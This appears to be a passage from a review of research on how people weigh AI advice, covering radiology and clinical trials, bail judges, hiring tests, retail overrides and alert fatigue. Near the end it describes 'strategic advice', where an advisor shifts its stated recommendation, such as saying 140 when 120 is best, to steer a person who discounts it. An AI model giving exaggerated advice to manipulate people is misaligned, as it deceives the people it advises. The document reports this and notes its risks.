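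With automation neglect alone, the AI would still have helped. Suppose the doctor in the example treats patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 40%. If the AI's evidence is independent and the doctor gives it half weight on the log scale, the ratio of 16 counts as 4 and the odds become 1 to 1. The doctor estimates a 50% chance instead of 80%, but still correctly decides to treat. With a weaker signal, the doctor might fail to change a decision that ought to change, but the patient would be no worse off than without the AI. Someone who only underweights the AI updates in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever they change a decision, a Bayesian would change it too.

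Ignoring the overlap removes this protection. If the AI adds a likelihood ratio of only 2, the right answer is 33% and the doctor should not treat. The doctor would not have treated without the AI either, at 20%. But a doctor who ignores the overlap reaches 50% even when giving the AI's advice half weight, and treats.

| How the doctor combines the evidence | Signals independent (true ratio 16) | Signals overlap (true ratio 2) |
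|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 80% | 33% |
| Full weight, ignoring overlap | 80% | 80% |
| Half weight, ignoring overlap | 50% | 50% |
| The radiologists' estimated weights, ignoring overlap | 38% | 38% |
| Without the AI | 20% | 20% |

The two errors can partly offset each other, as the fourth row shows. A doctor who uses the radiologists' estimated weights arrives at 38%, which is far too low if the signals are independent but close to right if they overlap. If they do overlap, persuading this doctor to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse by pushing it toward 80%.

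Ignoring the overlap can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have some condition, and for one patient the radiologist estimates a 50% chance from the X-ray while the AI estimates 40%. Because 40% is above the base rate, the AI's estimate on its own is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But suppose the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a shadow like the one on this X-ray is real, so that among patients with such a shadow, an estimate of 40% is half as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The correct estimate is then 33%, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap goes up to 73%. Giving the AI less weight makes this error smaller but cannot turn the increase into a decrease.

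Agarwal and colleagues sorted the actual readings by how ignoring the overlap would change them. The error below is the distance between the reported probability and the expert verdict of 0 or 1. This error averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Predicted change for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
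| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the gains in the first row and the losses in the other two almost exactly cancel.

These results support the model, although it was not preregistered. Radiologists also revised downward when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which rules out the simpler explanation that they fear liability and only ever revise upward.

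It is less clear whether the radiologists were irrational. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) argues that the correct Bayesian answer is not obvious when people do not know how an AI produces its recommendations. If a theory lets people hold any belief about how much the AI's information overlaps with their own, it can fit almost any response from someone who was not already certain. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of the AI. The participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray and had seen 50 examples of its output, so they had reason to expect some overlap. But the researchers needed machine learning and thousands of readings to estimate how much the AI added in each case.

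Double-counting is also less costly on average than the worst cases suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the expected squared error of someone who estimates a quantity with an AI's help and ignores the overlap:

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, τ_A is the AI's precision, and *T* is the sum of the precisions of the AI, the person and what was known beforehand. If these precisions are 4, 4 and 1, the person's error variance is 0.20 without the AI. With the AI, it is 0.11 if the overlap λ is zero, 0.16 if λ is one half, and 0.21 if both have identical information. In this example, the person gains on average from the AI unless the overlap exceeds 0.9, even though the AI misleads them in some cases.

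### Overconfidence and individual differences

In the radiology experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied which radiologists gained more, using the same 227 people and a wider set of 15 diagnostic tasks. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more. Radiologists whose match was one standard deviation closer gained about half a percentage point more, compared with an average gain of 0.52 points. This result is not statistically significant in some of Martin's alternative analyses, and it does not show that correcting someone's confidence would help.

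In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid 1,501 people to judge, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. When the AI was confident, people would have done better if they had just followed it. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI's information but trusted their own far too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

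This differs from the radiology result, in which people gave the AI far too little weight. Showing people how accurate the AI is might help those who underrate it, but it would do little for those who already rate it correctly and need to learn how often their own confident judgments are wrong.

### What clinicians do when they disagree with an AI

Other studies show how clinicians respond when they disagree with an AI, but don't separate the two errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 ear images, then again three months later with an AI's diagnosis beside each image. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 images. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these. Their final diagnosis was right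 in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted AI when they disagreed | Right after rejecting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

The professors did best without the AI, but the senior residents overtook them by accepting its answer more often. Doctors rejected the AI's answer in 104 of the 1,300 readings, and were more likely to do so when it was wrong. The five images the AI misread account for 65 of the 1,300 readings, but for at least 33 of the 104 rejections. Still, the doctors were right in only 33 of the 104 cases, and would have been right in at least 55 if they had accepted the AI's answer.

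Everyone used the AI in the second round, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Yi and colleagues also left out images that two experts disagreed on, which may be where a doctor's doubts about an AI are most useful.

Doctors were much less willing to switch in a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for abnormal growths in videos. In 15.95% of 1,034 decisions, the doctors gave a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice, nearly always because they stuck to an initial mistake. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 86 of 240 cases. They followed the AI from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 20 decisions. By these counts, the doctors' accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, while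 the AI was right 85% of the time.

Roser and colleagues think the doctors ignored the AI's guidance because of algorithm aversion, but if the doctors were overconfident in their own judgment, they would have behaved the same way. They rated the AI as fairly trustworthy, and when interviewers asked why they had ignored it, they often said that it "did not feel right". The AI's display may also have mattered. It marked suspicious areas with a colored overlay that sometimes flickered. The overlay was steady in 82% of the cases where doctors corrected an error and in 38% of those where they introduced one.

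### Earlier trials and what followed

Results from 2024 did much to establish the view that people waste AI advice. In Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or dismissal of correct suggestions. Chatbot users can lose the benefit by asking the wrong question, a risk that radiologists shown the AI's probabilities on screen did not face.

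Later studies of language models have been more favorable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions about five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better after seeing a model's suggestions, and the gap between junior and senior doctors disappeared. But they were answering the same cases a second time, which may account for part of the improvement.

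A meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that most gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks and no practice, and only ten of the 74 had any condition in which participants received the right answers as feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (a standardized difference of 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different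 from zero. The contrast was larger among studies in which the AI explained its output, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

### Splitting cases between human and AI

If people combine the evidence badly, an organization can stop asking them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For each AI signal, the best option τ is the one that minimizes

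*m* · *V*_τ(*s*ᴬ) + *C*_τ

where *V*_τ is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars, and *C*_τ is the cost of the radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

A study of radiologists concluded that cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. For airspace opacity, a common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's prediction. Radiologists who weighed the prediction correctly, by Bayes' rule, should see it in many more cases.

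Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then tested such a split on new participants in the fact-checking task, where the AI's judgments overlapped little with people's.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without the AI otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people who see its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

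Splitting the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than using either alone, and showing people the AI's probability in the cases left to them added almost nothing. But if a person has to make every decision, showing the probability is clearly worthwhile. The best split depends on how good the AI is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that even the best split would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

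Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed dividing the work between radiologists and AI. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes three versions. The AI could prepare the clinical background before the radiologist reads the scan, the radiologist could read the scan first and have the AI draft the report, or a hospital could allocate whole cases by difficulty. Only the third resembles the policy in the experiment, and it requires regulators to let an AI decide some cases alone.

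Better training could overturn the case for splitting. The radiology experiment did not test the effect of months of practice or feedback, and Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gives some reason for hope. But the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much, so a few dozen rounds of feedback may not be enough. Experience does change behavior over longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have begun checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change.

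Developers could also train AI systems to focus on information people are not already using, as Moehring suggested to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In the pneumonia example, an AI with a likelihood ratio of only 6, based on evidence the doctor had not considered, should raise the probability from 20% to 60%. The AI with a ratio of 16, whose evidence overlaps heavily with the doctor's, should raise it only to 33%. The doctor could also correctly treat the first AI's evidence as independent.

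## When overriding the AI is the right decision

An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. It is justified if it was the better choice given what the person knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Low adherence can reflect good judgment or wasted advice, and telling them apart requires knowing why people departed from the advice and what would have happened if they had followed it.

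### Grounds for an override

The person may know something that the AI does not. For example, a shop's buyer may have heard that a rival across the street is closing, which would not appear in the sales history the AI uses for its forecast. If such knowledge explains the buyer's overrides, the overrides should do better than the AI's recommendations on the measure the AI optimizes, and the difference should be largest where the AI has the least data.

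An AI can also pursue the wrong objective. Software that picks the treatment with the best odds of survival may choose badly for a patient who cares more about staying at home. Overriding the AI in such cases looks like a mistake by the AI's own measure, so evidence that the override was right has to show a gain on another measure that the patient or organization values. Someone should name that measure in advance, because almost any override looks good on some measure picked afterwards.

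Sometimes people override an AI because nobody can carry out its advice locally, as when it recommends a scan at a clinic whose scanner is broken. A record that the recommended option was unavailable is evidence for this explanation. If such obstacles explain the overrides, people should also follow the advice more often once the obstacles are gone.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms wanted people who would stay, since the first weeks were paid training and, among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%,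 so it contained useful information.

After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant from the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

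Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Those rated green stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and those rated yellow stayed 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this could be due to chance.

The managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it. The possibility that managers could not follow the advice is harder to rule out. The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers should run out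 of green applicants less often.

The study compares averages, so it cannot show what share of the individual exceptions helped. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers also caution that managers' impressions may be more useful in more skilled jobs.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Hoffman and colleagues could follow some of the applicants whom managers passed over. Usually, though, nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out, which is called the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. The lender in the earlier example had the same problem with applicants the loan officer turned away.

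Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. A judge detains 20 of them and releases 80, of whom 8 miss a court date or are arrested again. The misconduct rate among the people the judge released is 10%, but the algorithm would have released the other 20 as well, and the court's records don't show what they would have done. If 6 of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 14%, and the judge's overrides prevented 6 cases of misconduct but also detained 14 people needlessly. If none would have, the algorithm's rate is 8% and all 20 detentions were needless.

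*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns whether a machine was right only after acting, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational doctor may never discover how good the machine is, and may go on overruling it indefinitely.

Researchers can get around this in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, because the judges then see similar defendants on average. If one judge releases nearly everyone the algorithm would release, researchers can use that judge's results to estimate what would have happened to the people a stricter colleague detained. When no judge is quite that lenient, they can plot misconduct against release rates for many judges and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

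### Bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges and faced the same problem of missing outcomes. Later researchers cite it as evidence that an algorithm can do substantially better than a judge working alone. The comparison does not show whether a judge who sees an algorithm's advice can improve on it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides in 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, releasing 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

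A judge may override an algorithm simply because the judge is more lenient, which is a difference in values and not in skill. To set this aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎

*M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among defendants whom judge *j* released. *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the estimated rate if the court had released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. A judge with a positive Δ*M* would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking.

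On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than the algorithm's. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Judges in every group make some good overrides and some bad ones, so these figures don't measure the share of overrides that were right.

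The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This shows lasting differences in skill, but it does not prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

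The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not tell whose overrides to trust by ranking judges on how often they followed the algorithm. The two groups also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did better, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

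Greater adherence to the algorithm did not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before a reelection vote, judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct barely changed.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether private information explained the good overrides by building a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the first one. If a judge does better than this imitation, something outside those facts must be helping. The better judges beat their imitations, but the worse ones did less well than theirs, so whatever else those worse judges considered made their decisions less accurate. In a survey about setting monetary bail, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health,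 drug use and finances, and the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

The judges' objectives do not seem to explain the gap. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, and the share who did worse was still 91% when each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. The worse judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk.

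The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A court would therefore struggle to use them to let only its best judges override the algorithm.

### Stocking, pricing and packing

In commerce, the cases in which overrides help are sometimes easier to identify than the people who make good ones. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants did so 71.24% of the time and lowered profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for products in decline. A new product has a short sales history, so the merchants probably knew more about it than the tool did. The retailer could keep that benefit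 by allowing overrides only for growing products, which it can identify in advance.

In a study by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, store managers often departed from price recommendations in ways that suggested they paid more attention to inventory and sales than to revenue. The researchers tried two interventions that made revenue more noticeable. Whether the managers' overrides were mistakes depends on what the company wants. If unsold stock has costs that the tool leaves out, such as a crowded stockroom, a manager may be right to cut a price sooner than it recommends. If the tool already counts those costs, the manager is only reacting to the most visible number. To find out whether the managers were right, one would have to compare profits after all costs, with and without the overrides, because knowing which prices they changed is not enough.

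Packers in Alibaba's warehouses overrode software that recommended a box size for each order. The software ignored whether items could fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. On other orders they chose a larger box, perhaps to save effort. Sun and colleagues changed the software to adjust its recommendation when packers were more likely than not to override it. This reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. A record of overrides can thus show developers what an AI is missing. They lose that information if managers simply order staff to comply.

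### Averaging when one should choose

People with valuable private information can still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's forecasts. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using about the same weight every time, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. The researchers call this *naive advice weighting*, and it increased forecasting errors by 20% to 61%.

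Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two shops. The manager knows that the first will close for half the week and correctly expects it to sell 50. The manager has only a hunch that the second will sell 60, and it will actually sell 100. The manager should override the algorithm completely at the first shop and not at all at the second. Averaging the two forecasts for each shop would give 75 and 80, which are both wrong.

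No other fixed weight solves the problem. If *w* is the weight on the algorithm, the errors are 50*w* at the first shop and 40(1 − *w*) at the second, so the total is never below 40. The manager relies on the algorithm too much at the first shop, where the private information is good, and too little at the second, where there is none.

In a second experiment, telling people which factors the algorithm took into account reduced their errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. This result is more encouraging than that of the bicycle-rental experiment described earlier, in which charts explaining a model did little to make people choose it. A list of inputs serves a different purpose, because a manager can use it to see that the forecast includes the local weather but not the closure. In a third experiment, which encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the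 algorithm's forecast only on the basis of their private information, errors fell by 34%.

Similarly, a doctor who has a patient's clinical history could start from the AI's reading of an X-ray and ask only how much the history should change it.

### When the best decision is not the best advice

Most software that recommends a series of actions assumes that people will follow all of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study what it should recommend if they will not. Their model starts from a *policy*, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. People have a usual policy, π_base, and the software recommends another, π_alg. What they actually do is a mixture:

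π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

The adherence level θ runs from 0, when people ignore the advice, to 1, when they always follow it. The software must choose the recommended policy, π_alg, that gives the best results from the policy people actually carry out, π_eff. This recommendation may differ from the one that would be best if people always followed it.

Take a patient whose current drug gives 10 good months in the next year. The AI recommends stopping it and starting a new drug a week later, which would give 12. Stopping the old drug without starting the new one would give only 2. The doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what is customary. Custom is to leave the old drug alone, and it includes no plan for a patient who has already stopped it. The expected number of good months is

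(1 − θ) × 10 + θ × [θ × 12 + (1 − θ) × 2] = 10 + θ(10θ − 8)

| Adherence at each step | Stays on old drug | Switches | Left untreated | Expected good months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 10.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.0 |

Switching is the best decision, but recommending it helps only if adherence is above 80%. Below that, the AI should recommend staying on the old drug. Raising adherence from zero to 50% makes patients worse off, even though each recommendation is correct if the doctor follows all the others. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own example, which has the same structure, fully followed advice improves on usual practice by 10%, but the advice is worth giving only if adherence is above 95%.

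They also prove that, for any level of partial adherence, there are problems in which recommending the ideal policy does worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large margin. Advice designed for the actual level of adherence avoids this, because the software can always recommend what people already do. Partial adherence can even improve results. If the customary second step is better than the one the AI recommends, a mixture of the two policies can outperform both.

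The calculation depends on the doctor deciding separately at each step. If a single order stopped the old drug and scheduled the new one, each patient would get both steps or neither, and the expected result would be 10 + 2θ. Recommending the switch would then help at any level of adherence. Linking the steps this way, where a hospital can do so, is better than settling for weaker advice.

The basic model also doesn't account for why people depart from advice. If doctors skip the switch mainly for patients who are unlikely to start the new drug, few patients will go untreated, and the advice may be worth giving at 60% adherence. The software would wrongly withhold it because it treats justified overrides as random lapses. A hospital would therefore need to know both the average adherence rate and which patients miss the second step.

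Advice adjusted in this way may also no longer honestly state the best option. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyzes an advisor who anticipates how people will combine its recommendation with their own views and perhaps with a second AI's. Suppose a planner expects sales of 100, the best forecast is 120, and the planner always moves halfway toward advice. An advisor can get the planner to 120 by recommending 140. In an experiment with 69 people, advice shifted to counter a second AI's expected error reduced, but did not eliminate, the average error of their final forecasts.

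The method works only if the planner in this example believes that 140 is the advisor's real recommendation. A planner who discovers the exaggeration may discount the advice more heavily, and one who comes to trust the advisor completely will order 20 units too many. The method also works for any target the advisor's owner chooses, including one the planner would reject.

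## Clinical decision support before language models

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians recommendations or warnings about a particular patient. By the 1970s, some of these programs had matched or beaten specialists in tests, but doctors hardly used them. Medicine has half a century of experience with accurate machine advice that had little effect.

### The abdominal pain program

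In 1971 Tim de Dombal and colleagues tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients who came to a hospital in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. They entered the symptoms and examination findings that a doctor had recorded, and the program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses. They did not show its answers to the surgical team. Its leading diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Following the program would have led to six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, while the surgeons performed more than 20.

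Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, reported on 16,737 patients at eight English hospitals that introduced the diagnostic program. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Needless operations fell by almost half, as did the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery.

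Much of this improvement did not depend on the computer's advice. In four of the hospitals, some doctors received only a structured form for recording symptoms, and accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. It reached 64.8% where doctors had both the form and the computer, so the form accounted for more than half the gain. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks saw the share of appendices that burst before surgery in Leeds fall from 36% to 4% during a trial, then gradually rise again after it ended. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of recording findings for a computer.

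The program was also less accurate away from where it was first used. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases where Adams and colleagues could check it. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, where it was right 48% to 59% of the time, compared with 65% for the clinicians.

Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that doctors outside Leeds understood the terms on the form differently, and that hospitals receive different mixes of patients. In the Leeds test, 28% of patients had appendicitis. If a patient's symptoms are three times as common with appendicitis as without it, the probability of appendicitis rises from 28% to 54%. At a hospital where only 10% of such patients have appendicitis, the same symptoms should give 25%, but a program that still assumes the Leeds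 rate will report 54%.

Doctors also had practical reasons for not using the program. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors also saw little need for it. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis has little reason to spend five minutes checking it. In a study of a different advisory program, junior doctors in an emergency department were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% were correct.

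Only four of the 76 users who answered a survey by Adams and colleagues disapproved of the program on principle, while 30% complained that it took too long when they were busy. Sutton (1989) reported in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that the program was "little used" by the end of the 1980s. Clinicians lost little by ignoring its diagnoses at hospitals where it was less accurate than they were, such as the Scottish ones.

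### MYCIN

MYCIN, a computer program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used a doctor's answers to a series of questions to recommend antibiotics for patients with serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

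The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, so with only ten cases, the result shows only that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists. The scores are low partly because the raters disagreed. In one case, four raters prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

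Nobody used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they held it back because they expected doctors to reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its decisions. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The team had also lost two of its infectious-disease experts and struggled to find money to extend the program, and the computer scientists wanted to work on something new.

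Nobody asked doctors to rely on MYCIN, so its history is weak evidence that they distrust machines. MYCIN's builders applied what they had learned to ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in 1981. Doctors entered data into it instead of filling out a form by hand, and a session took five to seven minutes.

### From consultation to alerts

Doctors had to seek out advice from both the abdominal pain program and MYCIN. Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005) reviewed 70 trials in *Improving Clinical Practice Using Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found that decision support improved practice in 68% of them. None of the systems that clinicians had to seek out succeeded, compared with 75% of those that gave advice automatically.

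Kawamoto and colleagues identified four features that predicted whether a decision support system would improve clinical practice: the system gave advice automatically as part of the normal workflow, gave it when and where the decision was made, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, and generated the advice by computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 (94%) improved practice, compared with 46% of the others. The comparison is between different trials, so hospitals that built convenient systems may also have been better at getting staff to use them. The review also counted any statistically significant improvement as a success, however small.

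Most hospitals now deliver advice automatically through alerts in the electronic record. An alert consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when a doctor orders a drug that the kidneys clear from the body, the software looks up the patient's latest kidney test. If the result is below a set level, a window opens and recommends a lower dose. The doctor can change the dose, cancel the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. Other alerts appear at the side of the screen without interrupting the doctor, and a few, called hard stops, prevent the doctor from proceeding.

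The software can use only what is in the record, and it may check the wrong part of it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the patient's current admission. Another alert, meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

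### Why most warnings are false alarms

Automatic advice reaches doctors who don't ask for it, but it also causes *alert fatigue*, the habit of dismissing warnings after receiving too many that did not matter.

A warning can be accurate by the usual measures and still be wrong most of the time. Its *sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the probability that a flagged patient has it is

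(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and a warning system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 patients who have the condition. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 who don't, or 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or one in 12, are correct.

| Patients with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
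|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Raising the sensitivity to 99% hardly changes the alerts a doctor sees, because nearly all of them come from the 99% of patients who are well. Raising the specificity helps much more. But designers who fear missing a case often accept lower specificity in exchange for higher sensitivity, according to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*.

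A doctor can learn from experience to dismiss such a warning. If one alert in 12 is true, there is a 35% chance that a doctor's first 12 alerts are all false. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 11 times in 12. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding eventually becomes automatic and clinicians overlook the true warnings as well.

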